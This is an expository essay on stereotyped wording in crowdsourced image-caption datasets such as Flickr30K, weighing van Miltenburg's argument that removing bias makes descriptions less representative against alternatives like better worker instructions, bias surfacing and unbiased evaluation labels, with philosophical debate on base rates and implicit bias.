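# Removing Stereotypes from Crowdsourced Descriptions: Representativeness and the Case for Modelling Facts and Stereotypes Together

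## How crowdsourced image descriptions are made and where stereotypes enter

An image description, or caption, is a short text about what a picture shows. Software that writes captions learns from examples, and since about 2010 researchers have got many of these by crowdsourcing, which means paying strangers on the internet a few cents to write a sentence about a photograph. The writers describe what they see, but they also guess at people's jobs and family ties, and they mention some traits mainly when those traits surprise them. Much of this comes from stereotypes, which are beliefs, accurate or not, about what members of a social group are usually like or usually do.

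In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, the computational linguist Emiel van Miltenburg (2016) catalogued stereotyped wording in a widely used collection of crowdsourced image descriptions. He suggested that researchers design models to handle both facts and stereotypes, because removing the stereotypes might make the data less representative of how people describe things. Much of the argument since then depends on how the collection was made.

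### Building Flickr30K

The University of Illinois group behind Flickr30K asked people who knew nothing about the pictures to write captions, rather than gathering captions that already existed online. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) explained this choice in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*. People who post a photograph seldom state the obvious; they add what the picture leaves out, such as names or the location. In a random sample of 100 captions from an earlier collection of Flickr photographs, 67 gave information that nobody could get from the image.

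Rashtchian, Young and colleagues (2010), in *Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, found people to describe images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. An early round was open to almost anyone and paid ten cents for ten sentences, or about $1.30 an hour. The researchers complained of poor English and of descriptions that were "humorous or speculative". For the next round they admitted only US residents who had passed a test of forty questions. Thirty covered spelling and grammar, and ten asked which of two captions described a picture better. The pay rose to ten cents for five sentences, or a little under two dollars an hour.

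That setup produced Flickr8K, a set of about 8,000 hand-picked photographs of people and animals doing things. *From image descriptions to visual denotations* (Young, Lai and colleagues, 2014) extended it to Flickr30K, which has 31,783 photographs and 158,915 captions. Five people described each photograph independently, following the same guidelines.

Withholding context from workers keeps private knowledge out of their captions, since a stranger cannot name the people in a holiday snapshot. It does not keep out their general knowledge of how offices, families and sports work, and if anything it encourages them to use that knowledge to fill in what they aren't told. Hodosh and his co-authors nevertheless wrote that, because the workers got no context, the captions "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone".

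In the qualification test that Hodosh and colleagues published in an appendix, workers read that a good description "should not make unfounded assumptions about what is occurring in the image". The task screen did not repeat this rule. There, workers were asked to describe the people, animals, objects and activities accurately in one sentence of under 100 characters, and they saw a few graded examples. One of these, "The dog is angry because he is hungry", was marked "Bad: This is speculation." The test used a similar sentence about a dog's feelings. Neither the test nor the task screen included an example of a bad guess about a person's job, ethnicity or family, so a worker could follow the examples faithfully and still see nothing wrong with "businessman".

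The paper that introduced Flickr30K opens with a sample photograph of a grey-haired man in a suit and yellow tie. Three of the photograph's five captions describe him as working in business or finance. The paper presents these as ordinary captions, which they were by the collection's standards.

The other major collection of that period, MS COCO, had over a million captions by 2015. Its instructions to workers, given in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), ruled out speculation about what might have happened in the past or might happen in the future, and about what a person might say. They also banned proper names, but had no general rule against assumptions.

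### One photograph, five descriptions

Van Miltenburg's main example is image 8063007 in Flickr30K, a photograph of a man and a woman. The first crowdworker described "a blond girl and a bald man with his arms crossed" standing inside and looking at each other, which anyone can check against the photograph. The second wrote "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", and the third wrote "A manager talks to an employee about job performance." The fourth wrote "A hot, blond girl getting criticized by her boss", and the fifth wrote "Sonic employees talking about work."

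Four of the five, by van Miltenburg's count, contain information that cannot come from the image alone. The picture does not show who manages whom, or whether the two work together at all. Yet two workers independently made the woman somebody's subordinate, and nobody made her the boss. ("Hot" is a different matter, a judgment on her looks, which he left out of his analysis.)

The workers also left things out. None mentioned the two soap dispensers in the picture. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this gap between what is present and what people mention. It can be useful because it shows what people find worth saying.

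Rashtchian and colleagues had worried that speculative captions would make the data inaccurate and inconsistent. Van Miltenburg worries instead that shared stereotypes will make it consistently biased. If one worker in five guesses wildly, the other four outvote that worker, but when most workers share a stereotype, their guesses agree. In *Talking about other people*, Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) later extended this point to labels for people in general, noting that workers may apply a label reliably even when it is false.

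### How a captioning model learns from the captions

The captioning systems of the mid-2010s had two parts. One neural network turned the photograph into a list of numbers, and a second produced a sentence from those numbers one word at a time. Training adjusted the system so that, given a photograph, each word of its human-written caption became a little more probable. The system learned "bald", which is visible, and "boss", which is a guess, in the same way, as words that followed a certain kind of picture.

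Van Miltenburg (2017), in *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli*, calls the belief in neutral captions a useful simplification for this reason. If similar pictures get similar descriptions, and nothing else influences the writer, then a direct mapping from pictures to words is a sensible thing to learn. Chen and colleagues put a version of the belief into an equation. To explain how consistently people choose words, they let *w* stand for the use of a word and *o* for the presence of the matching object or visual concept, and assumed

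P(*w* = 1 | *o* = 0) = 0,

meaning that nobody uses the word unless the thing is there. They offered this as a simplification, and it fitted their data on word use reasonably well. It is easy to accept for "elephant". For "boss" it is hard even to say what *o* would be.

Researchers also use the captions to score a finished system, usually by comparing its sentence with the human captions for the same picture. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts how many of the system's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a human caption. It counts a repeated word at most as many times as the word appears in any single human caption, and it penalizes output that is too short. METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. CIDEr gives more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection, on the theory that common words carry little information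 about a particular picture.

Take two invented machine captions for image 8063007, "A worker is talking to her boss" and "A woman is talking to a man", and score them against the five human ones:

| Machine caption | Single words matched | Word pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| A worker is talking to her boss | 7 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| A woman is talking to a man | 6 of 7 | 0 of 6 |

The second caption is the safer description but gets the lower score. Replacing "woman" with "girl" would make its single-word score equal to the first caption's, but its word-pair score would still be lower. CIDEr would probably widen the gap, since "boss" must be much rarer in captions than "man". So a stereotype that several workers share affects the system twice, because it appears in both the training captions and the reference captions used for scoring.

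### Two kinds of stereotyped wording

Van Miltenburg sorts the wording that stereotypes produce into linguistic bias and unwarranted inference.

Linguistic bias is a systematic difference in word choice that depends on the social group of the person described. It can occur even when every word is accurate. It often takes the form of marking, where a speaker adds a word for whatever departs from expectation. People say "male nurse" and "female surgeon" more readily than "female nurse" and "male surgeon". *How stereotypes are shared through language* (Beukeboom and Burgers, 2019), a review of the psychological research, explains that the extra word places the person in a subtype, as an exception, which leaves the general belief about nurses or surgeons intact. Flickr30K's writers similarly mention ethnicity far more often for Black and Asian babies than for white ones.

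Negation is another way to mark the unexpected. "The garbage man was not stupid" makes sense only if somebody expected him to be stupid. One Flickr30K worker wrote that a little boy "is eating pie without utensils", and another described a man "not wearing a shirt" while playing tennis. Countless things are absent from any photograph, so a writer needs a prior idea of what should be there to choose one to mention.

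A single negation can therefore reveal an expectation, as in the pie example. Adjectives and similar modifiers are harder to interpret. A worker who calls a picture "a girls basketball game" may think of basketball as a boys' sport and be flagging the exception. The worker may equally be trying to be helpful and precise, and might have written "a boys basketball game" about the next picture. One caption cannot settle which is true, because the definition requires a systematic difference. To find one, a researcher has to collect pictures of girls' games and boys' games and compare how often the captions mention the players' sex in each. Even then, the result describes the writers as a group and doesn't show what any one of them was thinking.

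An unwarranted inference is a statement about a person or scene that goes beyond what the image shows. It can be identified by comparing a single caption with its photograph. Van Miltenburg went through part of Flickr30K by hand and grouped the cases he found into six categories.

| Category | Example from Flickr30K |
|---|---|
| Activity | A man and a woman face each other; a worker writes that he is scolding her |
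| Ethnicity | Workers call dark-skinned people "African-American" whether or not the photograph comes from the USA |
| Event | People sit in a gym; workers have them watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastens a climbing harness, according to one worker "in order to have some fun" |
| Relation | Older people have children around them; workers call them parents |
| Status or occupation | A man stands in a workshop; a worker calls him a graphics designer |

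The categories cover more than social stereotypes. The gym example rests on an expectation about gyms and isn't derogatory to anyone. An inference is "unwarranted" when the picture doesn't provide enough evidence for it, even if it is true. Many of the guesses will be right, since most gyms with seated spectators probably do have a game on, and many adults photographed with children are their parents.

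The line between seeing and inferring is also not sharp. In his 2017 proposal, van Miltenburg discusses a photograph of officers standing around someone in a grey sweatshirt. He accepts "policemen" as something in the image, presumably because uniforms are visible, but treats "arresting" as a guess, since the person may have fallen and the officers may be helping. A worker who wrote "Sonic employees" for image 8063007 might defend it the same way if the clothes suggested the American drive-in chain. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) is stricter about adjectives. It lists those for a person's ethnicity, mood, occupation or relationships among the concepts that an image cannot show. A count of unwarranted inferences will therefore depend on where the counter draws the line between seeing and inferring.

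Van Miltenburg hypothesizes that workers guess, even though the instructions discourage it, because nobody told them what the captions were for. Someone who does not know what the reader needs may supply as much information as possible.

### Where captions come from now

Researchers still pay people to describe pictures, but they now screen workers more and collect much longer descriptions. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) used a dataset in which Mechanical Turk workers described photographs region by region. The researchers admitted 120 workers from over 800 trial submissions, and about 80 of those workers contributed regularly. During the main task, automated checks tracked the number of words per image, typing speed and variety of vocabulary, and staff read the outliers. Such checks catch lazy work, but a fluent, detailed guess about who is married to whom would pass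 them.

However, hired writers now supply a much smaller share of image descriptions. LAION-400M, a standard public collection, holds 400 million images from the web with their alt-text, the short text that a page's author attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. Models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion have trained on this kind of web data. The Illinois group rejected similar material in 2013, and alt-text often describes little of what the picture shows.

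Models also write captions. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find nearly 200 million people in the dataset's images and had InternVL3, a vision-language model (one that handles images and text together), describe each of them. They chose InternVL3 after GPT-5.1 had compared sample captions from four candidates for correctness, accurate detail and fluency. The captions run to several sentences and mostly describe clothes, hair and posture, but they also include guesses. One caption of a woman in a blazer against a plain background calls the picture "a professional headshot" and adds that it is "likely intended" for some formal use, a guess that would fall under Van Miltenburg's category of goal.

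## The argument that removing bias makes descriptions less representative

Van Miltenburg discussed removing bias from crowdsourced descriptions in one short paragraph near the end of a four-page workshop paper. He wrote that his argument "is not that we should explicitly remove bias", but he did not advise against removing it. He thought removal may normalize the data into a form less representative of how people actually describe images. He argued more firmly that researchers should accept that the descriptions are biased. He saw this as a step towards models that can cope with "a mixture of facts and stereotypes".

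He objected to the stereotypes and warned in his conclusion that anyone who trains and evaluates models on such data is in effect teaching them to be biased. The same week, he told Motherboard, a technology news site, that the examples of sexism in the data were "not okay".

Written out with the steps he left unstated, the argument runs like this:

1. Stereotyped wording is a regular feature of crowdsourced image descriptions.
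2. It is part of how people describe images, and not an accident of the task.
3. Data without it therefore match people's descriptions less well.
4. Data for image description ought to match people's descriptions.
5. A model can learn from the mixed data without simply repeating the stereotypes.

Researchers should therefore leave the wording in and design models that can cope with it.

Van Miltenburg gave examples of biased wording and suggested that removing it could make the data match people's descriptions less closely. He gave no argument for the view that the data should match those descriptions, which is a judgment about what the data are for. He also left open whether a model can keep facts and stereotypes apart, calling it "an interesting challenge" to learn separate representations for what is visible and what people expect.

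Van Miltenburg's own work gives some reason to doubt that guessing is simply how people describe images. He suspected that workers guess because nobody told them what the captions were for. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, suggested that workers may also search for something to mention in dull pictures because they fear that a bland caption will get their work rejected. If either explanation is right, some of the stereotyped wording comes from the task. Someone describing the same photograph to a friend on the phone might guess less, so removing some guesses could make the captions more like ordinary description.

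### Writing descriptions and understanding them

Van Miltenburg thought it might be useful to suppress biases when producing descriptions and to emphasize them when interpreting descriptions that people have written. His example was that a system can interpret a caption better if it has the information that "baseball player" probably refers to a man.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures of baseball players, 80 show men and 20 show women. Writers use "female baseball player" for half the women and never write "male". The plain phrase "baseball player" then covers 80 men and 10 women, so a system that has learned this pattern can assign an 89% probability that the phrase refers to a man. A system that uses only the proportion of men among the players would assign 80%. The nine-point gain comes entirely from linguistic bias and disappears if a researcher removes the word "female" from the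 training captions. Whether it is fair to act on such a guess is a separate, ethical question.

For production, van Miltenburg proposed weakening the stereotypes. He pointed to a model that generates descriptions from German and English data together, and hoped that "multicultural" data would make models put less emphasis on features that stand out only to people from one country. His worry about representativeness therefore applies most strongly to interpretation, where the system has to deal with whatever people write. Researchers could use different versions of the captions for the two tasks.

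### How far removal moves the data

The descriptions of a single image can be treated as a probability distribution *p* over sentences, so that each of five different captions has probability 1/5. If a researcher deletes the captions with stereotyped wording and keeps a share *m* of the total, the probability of each remaining caption *s* rises from *p*(*s*) to *q*(*s*) = *p*(*s*)/*m*, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

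One way to compare the two distributions is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The deleted captions lose a total probability of 1 − *m*, and the surviving captions gain exactly that amount, so

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½[(1 − *m*) + (1 − *m*)] = 1 − *m*.

Another is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each surviving caption, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, then average over the new distribution. Every survivor has become 1/*m* times as probable, which gives

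KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = ln(1/*m*) = −ln *m*.

The order matters here. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is infinite, because the cleaned data give zero probability to sentences that people really wrote.

In image 8063007, the photograph of the man and woman whom several workers took for boss and subordinate, van Miltenburg flagged four of the five captions. So *m* = 1/5, the total variation distance is 0.8, and the KL divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). A system trained on the one remaining caption would learn that everyone describes this picture as a blond girl and a bald man looking at each other.

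The more workers share a stereotype, the smaller *m* becomes, so deletion distorts the record of human descriptions most for the pictures that give researchers the most reason to intervene. It also changes how much each picture counts in training. Image 8063007 would supply one training sentence instead of five, so it would have a fifth of its former weight unless the researcher corrected for this.

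If *m* = 0, no captions remain to compare, and the image drops out of the data. This can happen by chance because five captions are a small sample. Suppose one in five of the descriptions people would write for a picture contains no guesses. The chance that five independent workers all guess is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so deletion would eliminate about a third of such pictures. The losses would also be uneven, since pictures of women with babies would probably disappear more often than pictures of dogs.

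Rewriting changes the descriptions less than deletion does, although comparing whole sentences doesn't show this. The fourth caption of image 8063007 reads "A hot, blond girl getting criticized by her boss." Changing three words gives "A hot, blond girl getting watched by a man", which removes the guesses that the man is her boss and that he is criticizing her. The new caption also sounds more sinister than the original, which no distance measure captures. The table compares this edit with deletion, first over whole captions and then over the frequencies of the 53 words in the five captions together.

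| Change to the captions of image 8063007 | Distance over whole sentences | Distance over single words |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the four flagged captions | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Delete only the fourth caption | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Replace three words in the fourth caption | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Replace one word in the fourth caption | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Measured over single words, replacing one word changes the data about a seventh as much as deleting the caption. The two edits move the same amount of probability when the change is measured over whole sentences, because a caption with one new word then counts as a completely different caption. The word-level figures are probably the better guide for captioning systems, which learn to predict a sentence one word at a time. However, replacing one word may not be enough to remove the bias, since the man is still criticizing her if the researcher changes only "boss".

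### Representative of whom, or of what

These distances all use the original captions as the standard. Whether moving away from them is a loss depends on what the data should represent. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace several meanings of "representative", including typical, proportionate to a population, accurate and inclusive, and conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone".

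One of their historical cases fits image captions well. In 1862 the *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgment to report on the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they judged crops better than their neighbours did, not because they resembled other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department switched to having farmers report only on their own farms. Each farmer was now an example of farmers in general, so it began to matter whether those who answered resembled those who didn't.

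Crowdworkers can be asked to report accurately what is in a photograph, or they can be studied as examples of how people describe photographs. A guess about who is the boss is a mistake in an accurate report, but it is also evidence of how people describe photographs. The University of Illinois group recruited workers to report accurately, since it tested their English and their ability to recognise a good caption before accepting them. In the argument about representativeness, Van Miltenburg treats those workers as examples of how people describe photographs.

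*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) recommends judging representativeness against a stated purpose and a measurable concept. It distinguishes reflection, where the data mirror the target population, from coverage, where the data include the full range of cases. Deleting captions in which the man is the boss makes the data a less accurate reflection of what workers wrote, and it doesn't improve coverage because it adds no captions in which the woman is the boss. A researcher who wants coverage would do better to collect more descriptions.

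The argument is correct if the data should represent the people who wrote the captions, because the unedited captions are exactly what those workers wrote and removing anything makes them less representative. But the workers were US residents who had passed a test, and van Miltenburg complained to Motherboard that their captions train machines to look at images from "a white American perspective".

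Removing bias could even make descriptions more representative of describers in general. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recount an example from researchers who collected Chinese captions for Flickr8K. American workers called a woman taking a photograph "Asian", whereas Chinese workers called her "middle-aged". Deleting "Asian" from the American captions would bring them closer to the Chinese ones. Van Miltenburg was therefore right to say only that removing bias "may" make descriptions less representative.

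Their own 2017 study compared American, Dutch and German captions for the same 1,014 Flickr30K images, with five captions per image in each language. Workers in all three languages made unwarranted inferences. They often assumed that women with infants were the mothers, and some workers in each group called an older woman in one picture the grandmother. Dutch and German workers mentioned that someone was white only to contrast them with a person of another ethnicity in the same picture; the English captions had five exceptions. Explicit negations appeared in 27 English captions, 20 German ones and 11 Dutch ones. The paper calls these rates approximately the same, but the Dutch rate seems too low for that.

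These results weaken the earlier hope that multilingual data would neutralize stereotypes. Adding Dutch and German captions will not correct a habit that Dutch and German workers share. All three groups live in mostly white countries, and van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that workers there treat white as the default. Japanese workers who described the largely Western pictures in MS COCO kept writing "foreign" and "overseas" until the researchers told them to stop.

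Workers' background knowledge also shapes their captions. All five Dutch workers recognized a street organ that Americans called "a yellow truck" and "a strange looking wood trailer". The American captions reflect how Americans unfamiliar with street organs describe one, but they would be of little use to a Dutch reader.

There is still little evidence about which habits are general. The 2017 study covered three Germanic languages, and its authors acknowledged that their explanations were after the fact. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) likewise notes that earlier comparisons were small, used artificial images or covered only a few related languages. In 2016, Van Miltenburg advised also recruiting workers from Australia, the UK, India and Hong Kong, and recording their age and gender. This would make the data less like the existing captions, much as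 deletion does, but more representative of a wider population of describers.

If the captions should instead represent the world, removing bias may make them more or less accurate. Deleting the claim that the man in image 8063007 is the woman's boss loses no established fact, because nobody knows whether he is. Captions that mention ethnicity mainly for Black and Asian babies record a habit of the writers, but they are a poor guide to how many babies of each group are in the pictures. On the other hand, a researcher who rewrote captions so that half of all nurses were men would make them less accurate.

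Agreement between workers does not show which captions are true. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argued this in 2018 under the heading "Consistency is no substitute for truth". They discussed a system that predicts how people will judge a stranger's face on traits such as responsibility, egotism and emotional stability. People may give consistent ratings, and a system may learn to predict them, but neither shows whether the stranger is actually responsible. They argued that before using any label for people, researchers should ask whether it is reasonable to predict that kind of label from visual information alone. They thought that automatic descriptions of religion, weight or social group would probably do more harm than good, and called for guidelines on which labels to use when.

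The 2016 paper raised the concern that cleaned-up data would no longer show how people describe images, whereas the 2018 paper treats some of what people write as unfit for a machine to repeat. The two positions are compatible if the 2016 concern is mainly about interpretation and the 2018 advice about production, but the later paper doesn't draw that distinction.

In *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, van Miltenburg (2020) argued that the needs of blind and visually impaired users should determine what a description contains. He also argued that crowdworkers' captions are not a reliable basis for evaluating systems, because crowdworkers speculate. He proposed detailed guidelines, based on studies of users and on existing descriptions, and automatic checks that would flag violations to human writers or captioning systems.

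For visually impaired readers, matching what workers write without guidance has no value in itself. Some guesses could be removed without loss. Others might need to stay, and workers might even need to add some. For one dataset intended for visually impaired people, for example, the researchers interviewed potential users and then explicitly asked workers to describe emotional content. Workers for another dataset, VizWiz, are told that the description should be useful to someone who is blind. Van Miltenburg welcomed this but objected that the instructions mostly list what not to write.

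Under the current text of the EU AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training data for high-risk systems must be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose, and developers must also examine the data for possible biases and take measures against them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

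### Instructing workers, training models and informing users

The Motherboard article of May 2016 also carried two early responses. Julia Hockenmaier, who led the work on Flickr30K, said she would not be surprised if some captions conveyed racial or gender stereotypes. Her group had not intended this and had wanted "factual descriptions of the events and the people shown in the images". She suggested guidelines that explicitly instruct workers about stereotypes.

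Losing the stereotyped captions would be a gain for Hockenmaier's purpose. Better instructions also keep pictures from ending up with no captions, because workers write usable ones from the start. Her group's general rule against unfounded assumptions had not been enough, so the new guidelines would need examples of the guesses to avoid, such as those about rank and family ties. Van Miltenburg also wanted tighter control of the task, and told Motherboard that researchers should treat collecting captions more like a psychological experiment.

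Jeff Clune, a deep learning specialist then at the University of Wyoming, proposed changing how the model is trained. He said that a system that did not reproduce the biases in its data would have something wrong with it, but that developers could train software to ignore certain kinds of information, much as parents try to teach a child not to repeat everything it hears. This leaves the captions intact, as van Miltenburg wanted, but a system that ignores stereotypes cannot use them to help with interpretation. Van Miltenburg instead proposed models that learn stereotypes and visible facts separately. Both approaches require someone to tell the system which information is stereotype and which is fact. In 2016 the harm was still a prediction, since van Miltenburg had not tested whether software trained on the captions produced biased descriptions.

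A later paper, *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2021), proposes leaving the decision about bias to the user. It argues that removing bias can give people a false picture of the world, while properly managed bias can be informative. It proposes five steps: identification, measurement, indexing, surfacing and adjustment.

The main example is an image search for "nurse". The operators of the search engine identify a possible gender bias and measure it. Of the first 1,000 results, 870 show women and 130 show men. The operators index this finding and any fairness policies that might apply, storing them in a form the engine can retrieve. The engine then surfaces the imbalance by displaying the figures next to the results. Finally, the user can keep the results as they are or adjust them by asking for roughly equal numbers of women and men.

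If the engine balanced the results without telling the user, someone researching the profession might conclude that nursing has no gender imbalance. In *Data Bias Management*, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023) extended the example so that the label would also show that, by official figures, 89% of the nursing workforce was female in 2016. The engine would have to replace 20 of the 1,000 results to match that share, a total variation distance of 0.02, and 370 to reach equal numbers, a distance of 0.37. The results are therefore almost perfectly representative of the workforce but far from balanced. Demartini and colleagues use "representative" to mean a match with the workforce, whereas van Miltenburg meant a match with human descriptions.

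They also object that removal introduces its own bias, because somebody has to choose what to remove and how. That is true, but with surfacing, somebody also has to choose which results appear before the user adjusts anything and which country's workforce supplies the comparison. In 2023 they acknowledged that some people may not want to be shown evidence of discrimination.

The approach is harder to apply to a caption than to a page of search results. A user can compare the proportions in a thousand pictures of nurses with official statistics, but a reader cannot use a workforce survey to check whether the man in a single caption is a particular woman's boss. A system could report that several of five describers assumed he was. That would at least be honest, but a blind reader who wants to know what is in a photograph may not want to know what its describers assumed. Indexing would also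 require information about who wrote each caption, of the kind van Miltenburg wanted researchers to start collecting.

### When the test answers carry the same bias

Removing bias seems to reduce accuracy partly because of how researchers measure accuracy. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) criticizes the common view that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Researchers usually compare a model's answers with labels that people supplied. If those labels have the same bias as the training data, correcting the bias lowers the model's measured accuracy.

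In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, each shows a man and a woman at work, one of whom is the other's boss. The man is the boss in 50 and the woman in the other 50. Crowdworkers name the man as the boss in 80, including all 50 in which he is, so their labels are correct for 70 photographs. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly scores 100% when tested against them, while a model that always identifies the real boss scores only 70%. A researcher who has only the workers' labels will report that making the model fair reduced its accuracy by 30 points, even though the fair model is right about every photograph.

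Wick and colleagues could not get unbiased labels for real decisions, so they simulated them. In some tests they generated all the data artificially. In others they used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in a Florida county, treating its record of who reoffended as the truth and then adding biased labels. They measured fairness by comparing how often a model gave the positive label to each of two groups. When tested against the biased labels, the fairer models sometimes scored lower than an ordinary model, as earlier research had found. When tested against the unbiased labels, they scored higher, and the gap widened as the researchers added more bias.

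The result depends on Wick and colleagues' stated assumption that the true labels do not differ between the groups. If the man really were the boss in 80 of the 100 photographs, a model forced to name men and women equally often would get at least 30 wrong. When they left the real difference between groups in the COMPAS data, fairness similarly lowered accuracy until the added label bias was large enough for it to help.

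The NeurIPS reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but found its experiments weak. *ABCFair* (2024) later provided a test on a school-performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. There was a trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels, but the two rose together on the unbiased ones. Methods that scored better by the usual measure did worse against the unbiased labels.

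Captioning has the same weakness, because it uses human captions for both training and scoring. But unbiased labels are harder to get for captioning. A researcher can see from a photograph whether a man is bald, but would have to ask the people in it whether he is anyone's boss.

How much the objection matters depends again on what the captions should represent. A lower score is a real loss if the aim is to reproduce what people write, because human captions are then the right standard. If the captions should instead be right about the picture, a drop in BLEU after removal is ambiguous, because the system may have become worse at describing photographs or may only have stopped making the guesses that the workers made.

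## Ethical arguments for and against treating stereotypes as information

Whether a system should guess who is the boss is a question of ethics as well as test scores. Van Miltenburg hoped for models that could "accommodate" a mixture of facts and stereotypes. "Accommodate" can mean at least four things here, and the table applies each meaning to image 8063007, in which a man with crossed arms and a blond woman look at each other.

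| Meaning of "accommodate" | What a system would do with the photograph |
|---|---|
| Know that people hold a stereotype | Record that describers tend to take the man for the boss |
| Know a base rate, the real frequency of a trait in a group | Record what share of bosses are men |
| Apply either to an individual | Conclude that this man is probably this woman's boss |
| Repeat the stereotype | Write that a worker is getting a scolding from her boss |

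A system can use a stereotype to guess what a searcher wants without concluding anything about who manages whom in a photograph. For example, if someone searches a photo library for "boss with crossed arms", a search engine that has learned how people describe such pictures can return image 8063007, because the searcher may well have had a man like this in mind. Such guesses can still do harm, because someone who wanted a female boss will find pictures of one further down the results.

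Even an accurate stereotype can also lead to wrong guesses about individuals. Suppose that in 100 photographs like this one, the man is the woman's boss in 28, she is his boss in 12, and the two have some other relationship in the remaining 60, such as colleagues or customer and cashier. Men make up 70% of the bosses, so the stereotype that bosses are usually men is accurate, but a caption that calls the man her boss would be wrong 72% of the time. A describer who writes "her boss" guesses both that one of them manages the other and that the manager is the man, and the base rate supports only the second guess.

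### Gendler's dilemma

Some philosophers think that base rates create a conflict between being accurate and being fair. Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, described a dilemma for people who reject the racial divisions in their society. They can either remain ignorant of the relevant base rates, or learn them, absorb the associations that come with them, and use mental effort to keep those associations under control.

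Gendler's main example is the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black. Gendler points out that the woman, whatever else she did wrong, does not seem to have neglected the base rate.

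Neglecting base rates is a well-known mistake. Gendler illustrates it with an example from a handbook for CIA analysts. In an area where 85 of every 100 fighter jets are Vietnamese and 15 are Cambodian, a pilot identifies jets correctly 80% of the time. He will call 12 of the 15 Cambodian jets Cambodian, but also 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones. So when he reports a Cambodian jet, he is right only 12 times in 29, or 41%. Many people who hear the example guess about 80%.

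People sometimes neglect base rates on purpose. Gendler cites experiments in which Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked participants whether insurers could fairly charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. Most participants, especially liberals, accepted the risk figures until they learned that the figures correlated with race.

Gendler argues that absorbing the information in stereotypes has drawbacks even for people who reject them. She gives three examples. People are worse at recognizing faces of other races. People can score lower on tests after being reminded of a negative stereotype about their own group. White students who had just talked politely with a Black experimenter did worse on a test of self-control than those who had talked with a white one, and the difference was larger for students who more readily associated Black people with negative words. Gendler concludes that living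 in a society with such stereotypes appears to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

Some of this evidence has weakened. Gendler attributes the students' results to the effort of self-control, which supposedly leaves people with less self-control afterwards. In 2016, a project led by Martin Hagger tested that general idea in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. The Franklin case is also less of a dilemma than it seems. By his account, all the club's attendants wore uniforms. He was wearing a suit, so anyone who noticed his clothes could have told that he was not an attendant, however many of the attendants were Black.

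Gendler was writing about people, and mostly about race in the United States. Her dilemma loses some of its force for captioning software, which does not get tired or anxious from holding back an association. A developer could in principle build a system that stores the share of bosses who are men but never uses it in a caption. Similarly, Gendler suggests that someone who sets insurance prices might consider a figure correlated with race and then discount it for the sake of fairness.

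Andy Egan replied to Gendler in the same journal issue and agreed that the conflict is real. Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, describes their shared view as a "tragic normative dilemma", in which people cannot meet all their moral and intellectual obligations at once. Madva thinks people can escape the dilemma, but not by forgetting stereotypes. He explains in a blog summary, *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, that people who didn't know about stereotypes could not recognize when someone is wronged because of one. He thinks the problem is how easily stereotypes come to mind when they aren't relevant. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* makes a related argument, that people can arrange their surroundings so that nothing activates the stereotypes they have absorbed.

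For captions, Madva's point would be a reason to keep the stereotyped originals, because a developer who wants to check whether a system treats women as subordinates needs examples of such treatment. But an archive would be enough for this, and no captioning system would have to be trained on it.

### Accurate stereotypes and inaccurate judgments

Gendler and Egan assume that a person who ignores an accurate stereotype gives up some accuracy. Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, argues that the opposite is often true. She grants that a stereotype can help when there is no other information, such as when judging whether a woman picked at random is a scientist. She cites a figure that women made up 13% of people working in the sciences in the UK in 2014.

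Her question depends on the share of women who are scientists, but that figure gives the share of scientists who are women. Most men are not scientists either. The same mistake is easy to make with image 8063007, since most men are not bosses even if 70% of bosses are men.

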